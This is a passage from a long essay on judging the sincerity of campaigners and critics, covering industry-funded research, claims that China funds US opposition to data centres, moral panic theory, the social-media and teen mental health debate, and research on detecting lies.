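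Companies with a commercial interest sometimes fund sincere campaigners. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, took about $26 million for its campaign against coal, mostly from people connected with Chesapeake Energy, a producer of natural gas, which competes with coal. The club did not name the donors publicly until *Time* magazine reported the gifts in 2012. Its members had opposed coal long before the gifts and continued to oppose it afterwards, so the gifts are not evidence that they were insincere. The club was still at fault for concealing the donors, because supporters might have asked whether the money was making it less critical of gas.

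Proof that a campaign's leaders lied does not show that its followers were lying too, because most people who join a campaign know nothing about any deception or secret funding behind it. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because of Wakefield were frightened for their children. In the 1990s Philip Morris funded the National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers, and many of its members were in fact ordinary smokers who resented smoking bans.

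But parents who sincerely repeated Wakefield's finding added nothing to the evidence for it, however many there were, because they all got it from him. Parents who described what they had seen in their own child did add new evidence, but it was weak. Signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children have the first dose, so many parents would notice them soon afterwards even if the vaccine didn't cause autism.

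### How money changes research without lies

Funding also influences what scientists publish, mostly in less crude ways than Cole's fee. The best-known evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

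One innocent explanation for sponsors' better results is that companies pay for trials of their most promising products. Tamar Oostrom (2024) tested this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which the same pairs of drugs were compared under different sponsors. Oostrom found that a drug looked 36 percent more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial than when the same drugs were compared without that manufacturer's funding. The quality of the drug can't explain that gap. An earlier review by Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) had found the same pattern. Its title began *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 percent of the trials they examined.

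The scientists need not have falsified anything. Lundh and colleagues found that the industry's studies were about as good as the others on the usual measures of quality. But a sponsor can choose a weak rival drug, give the rival at a poor dose, or measure the outcome on which its own product does best. The simplest method is to leave disappointing trials unpublished, and Oostrom found more evidence of this than of differences in design or patients. Suppose a company pays for ten sound trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, and by chance five favour the drug and five favour the rival. If the company publishes only the five that favour its drug, doctors will wrongly conclude that the drug is better, even though each paper is accurate.

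A company can get the results it wants by choosing whom to fund. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) modelled this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Scientists honestly differ about methods, and some methods happen to make a product look good. If a company funds the scientists who already use those methods, they will publish more, train more students and have more influence, even though none of them has changed their mind or hidden a result. The tobacco industry did something similar when it paid respectable scientists to study other possible causes of lung cancer. Much of that research was sound, and the companies used it to suggest that it was still unclear whether smoking caused the disease.

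The same pattern appears in research on genetically modified crops. Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues (2016) looked at several hundred papers on crops engineered to resist insects. About 40 percent had a financial conflict of interest, usually an author employed or funded by a company that sold the seed, and those papers reached conclusions favourable to the companies about 50 percent more often. This correlation doesn't prove that the money changed the conclusions, because companies may choose to study the crops that work best. Money from a technology's opponents can have the same effect, as Wakefield's did, but researchers have measured it much less.

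These figures are averages over many studies. How much a listener should discount one paid speaker is a separate question, part of the broader question of what a speaker's motives show about their arguments.

### Does China pay for opposition to data centres?

In 2026 people with a financial or political stake in AI accused American opponents of data centres of being a front for China. In May Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on a podcast popular with technology investors that it was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports both remarks and notes that many of the theory's wealthy supporters have investments in AI.

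The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor and television personality behind Stratos, a data centre complex planned for up to 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. The county's commissioners approved it on 4 May, at a meeting so angry that they left the room and voted by video. O'Leary then posted that more than 90 percent of the protesters had been paid and bussed in. According to Fortune (2026), he offered no evidence, and reporting by the *Salt Lake Tribune* contradicted him.

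A week later he went on Fox News and named two "cells" that he said were working for China: the Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. As evidence, he cited his staff's "deep dig into the IP addresses". An IP address can suggest where a comment came from, but it can't show who paid for it. Staff at the Alliance said he had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Reporters checked the group's tax filing, which showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to the previous ten years.

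On 25 June O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China funded either group or the three people he had named. The groups and two of those people sued him and Fox News for defamation in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* that, according to their lawyers, he backed down only after a legal demand. O'Leary's lawyer called the lawsuit a "cash grab" and said it would bring out the facts about a misinformation campaign. Fox News said it had corrected the record. In September O'Leary and Fox News asked the court to dismiss the case, and Banta (2026) describes O'Leary's defence in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims as fact*. Taylor Knuth, the third person he had named, sued separately in October, according to Huntsman (2026) in *Another Utah Resident Sues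 Kevin O’Leary*.

The retraction doesn't show that O'Leary lied. He had seen a sudden wave of hostile comments, his staff had told him something about where they came from, and he had a lot of money at stake. He may well have believed what he said, and so may the people who repeated it. A Utah senator who had shared the claim apologised in June, saying "I was duped".

### The Chinese accounts that did exist

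Investigators did find a Chinese operation, but it was nothing like the one O'Leary described. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts. Their users wrote instructions in Chinese, posed as Americans and asked for short comments and cartoons blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted the results on X, often beside links to real news stories. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

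OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." The finding is easier to believe because OpenAI needs data centres and would have gained from a more alarming one. OpenAI could see what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, but not operations that used other tools.

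Later inquiries found more activity of the same kind. In July the *New York Times* reported that Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, had analyzed posts by Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed Alethea's examples and found that nearly all of them repeated or translated work by American journalists and researchers. A few were more troubling, such as fake pages that seemed to be run from Bangladesh. Alethea had warned of "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if the activity continued, but it told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

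In August, X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. Axios reported this in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The headline was much stronger than the finding, and the article itself described local opposition as "very real".

There is also a claim about American activists, which Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate in June (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). The main example in his letter was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai who has funded left-wing groups in the United States. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes the letter and a September post by President Trump, which said "the only one that is happy about it is China".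 The department has apparently not announced a result.

Some groups of this kind do campaign against data centres. *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* (Catenacci, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, reports that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation helped a Georgia coalition block a project near Atlanta. The coalition said it objected to pollution, noise and higher bills. If the party's help mattered as much as the article suggests, that is a reason to ask who organised the campaign, but residents can object to noise without a party's involvement. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) reviews the main reports and concludes that such groups had succeeded in one or two places, alongside many angry local people.

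### What the polls add

Opposition to AI data centres is far too common to be the work of a few hundred accounts. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building one locally, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. For comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centres. In a follow-up survey, half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills.

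Polls with other wording give somewhat different figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* put opposition at 61 percent in August, up 12 points since February and March. Over the same months, residents were fighting real projects in dozens of states and national news organisations were covering the fights, which may explain a rise that could otherwise look suspicious.

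Chinese operators would want to join this quarrel whether they or Americans had started it. OpenAI notes that foreign operations have long attached themselves to local issues and sincere beliefs. Finding a few hundred fake accounts is therefore about equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the finding should hardly change anyone's estimate of where the opposition came from. It would be much more telling to find that the accounts' claims spread widely before local people were making them, or that money from Beijing had reached the organisers.

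That second kind of evidence exposed Brown and Wakefield, and it can take years to come out. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, in the report Michigan Public republished, that he couldn't rule out quiet payments to influencers, although his team hadn't found much. He also doubted that China would need to pay anyone, since the people talking about data centres already had strong opinions.

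## Moral panic as an explanation of opposition

Seventy-one percent of Americans oppose data centres, which is too many people for anyone to have paid. People who want to dismiss such widespread opposition to a technology often call it a panic instead. They accept that the opponents are sincere but suggest that their fear has little to do with the facts. Sociologists have studied such episodes as "moral panics" for more than fifty years, but they define the term more narrowly than people making the accusation usually do.

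### Mods and Rockers

At Easter 1964, groups of teenagers scuffled and broke windows in Clacton, an English seaside resort. Newspapers described something close to a war between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the reaction in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which made the term "moral panic" famous.

*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) breaks Cohen's account into steps. People come to see a group or an event as a threat to society's values, and the media present it as a stereotype. Then "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" condemn it, experts explain it, and the authorities respond. Finally, the problem fades or gets worse. In 1964 the press exaggerated the clashes between Mods and Rockers, predicted that worse would follow, and turned the two names into signs of danger. Cohen thought journalists did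 this through their normal work of reporting disorder and explaining it with ideas they already had about who causes it, rather than through a conspiracy.

Cohen called the people blamed in a moral panic "folk devils". Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that people in a moral panic treat the bad behaviour as a symptom of wider decline. For example, after a series of fatal shootings in London in 2007, the Conservative politician Alan Duncan said that Britain needed to be "recivilized". His evidence included asthma, poor foreign-language skills and a shortage of organ donors in the country.

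### Who has to pretend

In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda defined a moral panic by five features: heightened concern, hostility towards the people held responsible, wide agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and alarm that rises and falls quickly. They also compared three models of how panics start.

| Model | Source of the alarm | Does anyone have to pretend? |
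|---|---|---|
| Grassroots | Anxiety that is already widespread among the public | No |
| Elite-engineered | Powerful people who want to distract the public from problems they can't or won't solve | Yes, the elite, who know the threat is exaggerated |
| Interest-group | Campaigners, professions, police or media, who may gain from the alarm | No |

Even in the elite-engineered model, where elites deceive the public, the deception works only if the public's fear is sincere. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that elites usually played a small part, and that the most effective panics combined public feeling with middle-class campaigning. So someone who calls a protest a moral panic is not accusing the protesters of lying, and may not be accusing anyone else of deception either.

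A campaign about missing children in the United States shows how sincere people can spread a false figure. It grew after the 1981 murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh, whose parents became prominent activists. Nobody could reasonably doubt that their worry about child abduction was sincere. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished every year, but most of the children counted in that figure were runaways, and journalists began to attack it in 1985.

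The targets of a panic sometimes benefit from it. Garland describes how record producers in the British Acid House scene tried to provoke outrage about drug use at raves, because the outrage would give their music free publicity.

Alarm about a technology doesn't always fit the criteria for a moral panic. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, but parents who worry about a new device usually see its young users as victims. They may direct their hostility at the manufacturer, or at nobody. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* separates moral threats from physical ones, and a resident's worry about her well concerns a physical threat. It also describes moral panics as "rational, routine features of social order", so even the sociologists who defend the concept don't use it to mean that people are irrational.

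### Radio addiction and Orben's cycle

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them the way a chronic alcoholic drinks. The children who consumed more were more nervous, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well. Radio was still fairly new. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940.

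In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a pattern she calls the Sisyphean cycle, after the man in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. She divides the cycle into four stages.

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads among the young. Adults assume that it affects every child in the same way, and connect it with some change that already worries them, such as rising crime.
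2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians take up the issue, because standing up to an industry on behalf of children is popular and easier than reducing inequality. They ask scientists for the answer.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have little theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which children, which content, and whether troubled children seek the technology out.
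4. **No progress, new panic.** The answers come too slowly to guide policy. Another technology arrives, and everyone's attention moves to it.

Preston's work belongs early in the third stage. Nervous children who slept badly may have listened to more radio, in which case the dramas weren't the cause. Nothing suggests that she was insincere. She made the easy mistake of treating a habit as the cause of a problem because the same children had both.

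People worried about a medium have also accepted weaker proof that it is harmful than that it is safe, much as Martin did with his two studies of the wells. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to minimise television's effect on children just because the research lacked straightforward statistical proof. A doctor might defend that as caution, but anyone applying the same rule to radio would have condemned it too.

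Orben's history shows that people dropped the old fears, but it doesn't show that the fears were false. She writes that evidence did not calm the public about any of these technologies, and that people moved on to worrying about the next one. Parents stopped worrying about radio, for example, because they had television to worry about.

### The psychiatrist who altered his evidence

Comic books were the next target. In March 1948, according to American Heritage's *Funny Business*, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a symposium that all the troubled children he had studied read many comics, and that the comics were partly to blame for their delinquency. In 1954 he published *Seduction of the Innocent*, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics. Publishers adopted a strict self-censorship code, and the industry shrank drastically.

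Wertham's main observation was weak evidence even if it was accurate. Market surveys found that more than 90 percent of American children read comics, often avidly. Most children in almost any group would therefore have been comic readers, whether or not comics caused crime, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The observation wasn't always accurate either. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared the book with Wertham's private files, which opened to researchers in 2010. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes what she found. Wertham quoted a boy who connected his own sexual behaviour with Batman and Robin, but left out that the boy preferred Superman and war comics, and that the other boy involved had previously assaulted him. He attributed remarks by one fifteen-year-old, Carlisle, to five different boys, and dropped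 Carlisle's comment that he had also learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl called Dorothy without mentioning that she was in a gang, that she had a reading disability, or that he had never met her.

Readers in 1954 couldn't have discovered any of this, because the book had no citations. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the *New York Times*.

The rest of Wertham's life suggests that he sincerely cared about children. He founded a clinic in Harlem for poor Black patients, as Allen notes in *Seduction of the Innocent*, an article for the Library of Congress. Lawyers used his research on the harm of segregation in arguing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended segregation in American public schools. He had campaigned for children for years when he had little to gain from it.

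Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's conditions for sincere argument require a person to believe both his premises and his conclusion. Wertham probably believed his conclusion, but he can't have believed all his premises, since he had rewritten some of them. He may have thought he was only making a true story clearer. Someone committed to a cause can be more tempted to alter evidence than someone hired to argue for it, because he is already sure what the evidence ought to show. We can't infer much about the accuracy of Wertham's quotations from his commitment, so checking them meant reading his archived papers, as Tilley did.

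Her discovery discredits Wertham's evidence that comics were harmful, but it does not show that they were safe. Nor does it show whether the teachers, judges and parents who had complained about comics since the 1940s were sincere.

### The panic about Martians

Journalists can exaggerate the public's panic about a threat as well as the threat itself. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, with fictional news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. The next day, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that listeners had panicked, and people still repeat the story that large numbers of terrified Americans fled their homes.

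The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* is mostly a myth. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast, and only about 2 percent said they were listening to Welles.

*The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, gave scientific support to the story that the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* caused mass panic. Cantril estimated that 6 million people heard the play and more than a million of them were frightened. His estimate came from a poll taken about six weeks later, after heavy newspaper coverage, and it counted people who said they had been "frightened" or "disturbed", whether or not they had panicked. His team also interviewed 135 people in depth, but chose most of them because the broadcast had upset them.

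The historian A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters sent to Orson Welles and the federal regulator about the 1938 radio broadcast of The War of the Worlds. Some described real fear, but very few described people fleeing. Pooley and Socolow think that newspapers inflated the story to make radio look irresponsible, because it had been taking their advertising. The newspapers certainly had an interest in discrediting radio, but editors working late with scattered agency reports could have produced much the same front pages without it. The evidence that newspapers exaggerated is therefore stronger than the evidence of why they did it.

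### Were past alarms false?

Defenders of a technology often argue that present fears about it are groundless because past panics about novels, radio and comics were groundless. The argument has some force. If nine of the last ten new media had turned out harmless, a 10 percent chance of harm would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next one.

Public alarm about a new medium doesn't justify lowering one's estimate of the chance that it is harmful. If the public becomes alarmed about 90 percent of harmful media and 80 percent of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90/80, or about 1.1. Someone who initially put the chance of harm at 20 percent should then raise it to about 22 percent. The alarm is only weak evidence of harm because the public reacts almost as often to harmless media.

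The prior also depends on which past alarms go into the sample. Orben quotes a child-study expert, Sidonie Gruenberg, who in 1935 listed earlier inventions that had frightened parents. Her list includes films, the telephone, cheap paperbacks and the automobile, which was then killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. Modern versions of the list omit cars because parents' worries about them don't seem foolish.

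Many alarms about technologies other than media have proved right. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain didn't ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted the theory, but in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

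The European Environment Agency collected fourteen such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), and a second volume in 2013 added others, including leaded petrol and tobacco. Governments usually had good reason to act long before they did, and the reports show that ignoring a warning can have very serious consequences. But the agency mostly chose hazards already known to have turned out badly, so its reports can't be used to estimate what proportion of warnings are correct.

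Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues approached the question from the other side in 2007. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, meaning that a government had acted against a risk that was minor or didn't exist. They found 88, and judged that only four deserved the name:

- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, when the expected epidemic never came
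- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which caused cancer in rats in a way that doesn't apply to people
- fears that irradiated food would harm the people who ate it
- the response to a disease of maize, southern corn leaf blight

Only four of the 88 cases were confirmed as false alarms, but that doesn't mean the other 84 alarms were true. Some of those risks were real, but the researchers rejected other cases because the science was unsettled or because no government had ever regulated the supposed risk. Preston's warning about radio couldn't count as a false alarm under that last rule, however wrong it was. The review does show that the lists of false alarms circulated by critics of regulation are unreliable.

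The choice of which past technology to compare a new one with should depend on how the new one is supposed to do harm. Otherwise, people can pick a comparison that supports almost any initial estimate of how likely the fears are to be justified. A new chemical is more like asbestos than like a comic book, and a new app for teenagers is probably more like television than like either.

### Out of proportion to what?

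Disproportion is the hardest of the five criteria to establish. It is also the most important, because it distinguishes a moral panic from any other public reaction to a problem.

Stuart Hall and his colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that Britain's alarm about street robbery, or "mugging", in 1972 and 1973 was a moral panic. According to Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall Policing the Crisis* (2014), recorded assaults with intent to rob rose by an average of 33.4 percent a year from 1955 to 1965, but by only 14 percent a year from 1965 to 1972. Because this growth had slowed, Hall concluded that it couldn't explain the alarm.

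Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, objects that this confuses the rate of growth with the size of the increase. If there had been 100 of these robberies in 1955, those rates would give about 1,785 in 1965 and 4,470 in 1972. The average annual increase would be about 170 robberies in the first period and 380 in the second, so the number of extra victims each year would more than double while the percentage growth rate fell.

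Waddington's other objection applies to every use of the term. To call a reaction disproportionate, you have to know how big the threat is and how much concern it deserves. Hall's group offered no standard for either, so they could not distinguish a moral panic from a sober appraisal.

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replies that some critics contradict themselves by arguing both that nobody can measure proportion and that the fear of LSD in the 1960s was proportionate to the danger. Goode thinks there are usable clues to a panic, such as false stories that spread unchecked, extreme language, and much less concern about equal or greater harms. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today". A 1967 study's claim that the drug damaged chromosomes was widely reported, and its refutation four years later got far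 less attention. Drinking during pregnancy, which does harm babies, caused no comparable outcry.

These clues are more useful for detecting exaggeration than for measuring danger. False stories also circulate about real epidemics. If people fear LSD more than alcohol even though alcohol does more harm, they may be worrying too much about LSD or too little about alcohol.

Garland argues that researchers can often measure how common a behaviour is and how much damage it does, though potential threats are harder to measure. But sociologists have no special authority on the moral judgement of how wrong the behaviour is, and so how much outrage it deserves. He notes that they rarely call an alarm a moral panic when they share the concern behind it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics declined to apply the term to the American reaction, although they noted that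 the term fitted in most respects.

The researcher's own assumptions can also be wrong. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, planned to argue the same about child pornography on the internet. He found that there was a great deal of it and that it was worse than most people imagined, so he wrote a book raising the alarm.

Cohen never claimed that a moral panic requires an imaginary problem. He later wrote about the opposite error, denial, in which people insist that nothing happened, that it wasn't what it looked like, or that it wasn't really bad. Tobacco executives and their scientists made versions of all three claims. Garland observes that this field of sociology has terms for overreaction and underreaction but none for a proportionate reaction.

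Waddington's objection means that calling a reaction a "moral panic" can't show that the danger is small. Someone has to show that first with evidence about the danger, and the label then adds only a theory of why people overestimated it.

### Haidt, Odgers and Orben on teenagers

The debate over social media and teenagers' mental health is the leading current example, because the two sides disagree about how large the harm is.

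The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media seriously harm teenagers. Depression among American teenagers more than doubled in the decade after 2010, as smartphones and apps such as Instagram became part of their daily lives. The rise was especially large among girls, who use social media more, and mental health worsened in several other countries around the same time. Haidt also relies on experiments in which people felt better after cutting down on social media, and on a study of Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004, in which students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college.

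The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small ones or none. Most of the data are correlational. Studies that follow young people over time tend to suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or differently, which could also explain Preston's results. Odgers worried that blaming phones would distract people from other causes of distress.

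In one of the best-known analyses, published in 2019, Orben and her colleague Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this figure lumps television together with social media, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would account for about 2 to 4 percent of the differences. That share is several times larger but still small, and the correlation doesn't show that social media affects well-being.

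Experiments also find small effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Among about 35,000 users, average emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. The participants were all adults, and their friends stayed online.

Haidt's most important reply is that a girl who quits an app alone may feel lonelier if her whole class socialises through it, even if the class would be happier without it. An experiment on individuals would then find little or no benefit from quitting, even though the app was harming everybody. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because small results from such experiments no longer count against it. Only studies of whole schools or countries could settle the question.

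### Panic on one side, industry money on the other

Supporters of each side in the debate over smartphones and teenagers have a ready explanation for the other side's views. Odgers's 2024 essay in *The Atlantic* ran under the headline "The Panic Over Smartphones Doesn't Help Teens". The alarm over smartphones only partly meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. Concern is high, and there is hostility, though mostly towards companies rather than teenagers. The criteria also include consensus and volatility, but experts disagree and the alarm has lasted about a decade. Whether it is disproportionate depends on whether Haidt is right that smartphones harm teenagers, so calling it a panic can't be an argument against him.

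People who share Haidt's view suspect that companies have influenced the research, and they have some evidence. In a 2026 analysis, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that about half the social media research in leading journals came from teams with ties to the industry, such as earlier funding or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. As with drug trials, the figure describes a whole literature. It is not evidence that any particular sceptic, such as Odgers or Orben, has taken money or changed a conclusion.

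Orben is the psychologist best known for describing technology panics, but she wants governments to act sooner. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued that companies take advantage of slow research. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper, companies leave safety research to outside scientists, withhold the data those scientists need, and then cite the lack of proof as a reason not to regulate. Orben and Matias proposed that governments begin testing safety measures on weaker evidence than they now require, and on weaker evidence still if a company obstructs research.

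### Company documents and jury verdicts

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that on most of the other problems in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The figure was based on what girls believed about the app's effect on them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

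The company, now called Meta, had also run an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury. According to court filings made public in November 2025, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the filings say it decided internally that media coverage had biased the participants. One employee compared keeping the results quiet to the behaviour of tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

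The criticism of the method has some merit, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But a company that wanted to know whether it was harmful could have designed a better study. The filings are stronger evidence that Meta avoided finding out than that it knew of a large harm to teenagers and lied about it. The tobacco papers proved more, because they showed company scientists and lawyers privately accepting what their employers denied.

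Juries have now heard some of this evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. One campaigner said that "Big Tech's free rein to addict and harm children is over" (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

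Most of the later cases have ended without a verdict. In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state and territory, and promised to change how its apps work for teenagers. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October Meta also settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was starting, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant. Thousands of lawsuits are still pending. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

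The Los Angeles verdict concerns the design of two products and harm to one person. A jury could be right about her even if social media had little effect on the average teenager, just as a food can be dangerous to someone with an allergy and harmless to most people. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### Age bans

Some governments have acted before researchers agree. On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps. By mid-January the companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. Countries including Denmark, Malaysia and Spain announced plans for their own age limits between November 2025 and February 2026.

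A parent can support a social media ban without accepting all of Haidt's claims if she thinks the possible harm is serious and a fourteen-year-old loses little by waiting. Another can believe social media is harmful but oppose the ban because checking ages means collecting sensitive data about everyone, or because isolated teenagers find help online. Neither parent can learn from the number of closed accounts whether teenagers are happier.

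The Australian law comes closer than earlier experiments to testing Haidt's argument about friends, because it is meant to remove whole classes of teenagers from social media at once. If he is right, their mental health should improve by more than the small amounts found when individuals quit alone. But the test works only if the teenagers leave, and many know how to lie about their age to stay on.

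## Tests for sincerity, applied to the dispute over AI warnings

Parents who want age limits and companies that oppose those limits both say they are thinking of the children. Decades of experiments suggest that listeners can't tell from a face or a voice who means it, though most believe they can. The experiments also suggest that listeners would do better to look at what the speakers have done and written.

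### Judging by manner

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 research reports, in which nearly 25,000 people had judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no special equipment and knew nothing else about the speakers. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies.

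The judges suspected a lie in 47 percent of the cases where there was one and in 39 percent of the cases where there wasn't, so a hunch that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Cole is lying, and then notices that he looks shifty, should raise that estimate to about 23 percent.

Later research has mostly explained why people are so bad at detecting lies. Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded in 2011 that judges fail mainly because liars and honest people behave very much alike, rather than because judges watch for the wrong signs. Timothy Luke argued in 2019 that even the small differences in behavior reported in published research are probably exaggerated, because many of the studies were small and journals prefer striking results.

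Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reported more hopeful results in 2023. In nine experiments, people who judged statements only by how detailed they were got between 59 and 79 percent right. But those speakers were describing what they had been doing, and invented accounts of that kind tend to lack detail, while a rehearsed speech about wells may not. The method also wouldn't help with Martin, because he isn't lying.

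In ordinary life, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked roughly 200 students how they had discovered a recent lie. Most described a tip from someone else, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie was told. Harold Brown, Wakefield and Midgley were found out in much the same way.

### Seven tests of conduct

An outsider can judge a person's sincerity by testing seven aspects of their conduct. No single test is reliable alone, because an honest person can fail it and a dishonest person can pass it.

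The most revealing test is whether people say the same things in private as in public. Edison's letter about alternating current matched his public warnings, while Midgley's letter about his lungs contradicted his performance for reporters. But an honest doctor may admit doubts to a colleague that she leaves out of a leaflet, and anyone who searches ten thousand of her emails will probably find a sentence that looks bad. The test also misses liars who are careful not to write anything down.

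An interest can't have produced a belief that came before it. If Martin had warned about groundwater for years before anyone proposed a data centre, his hatred of this one wouldn't explain his view of the wells. Many honest people fail this test because the interest made them pay attention. The Cumbrian farmers had little reason to think about caesium in peat until it fell on their hills. Some dishonest people pass, because they can keep repeating an old opinion for the salary after they stop believing it.

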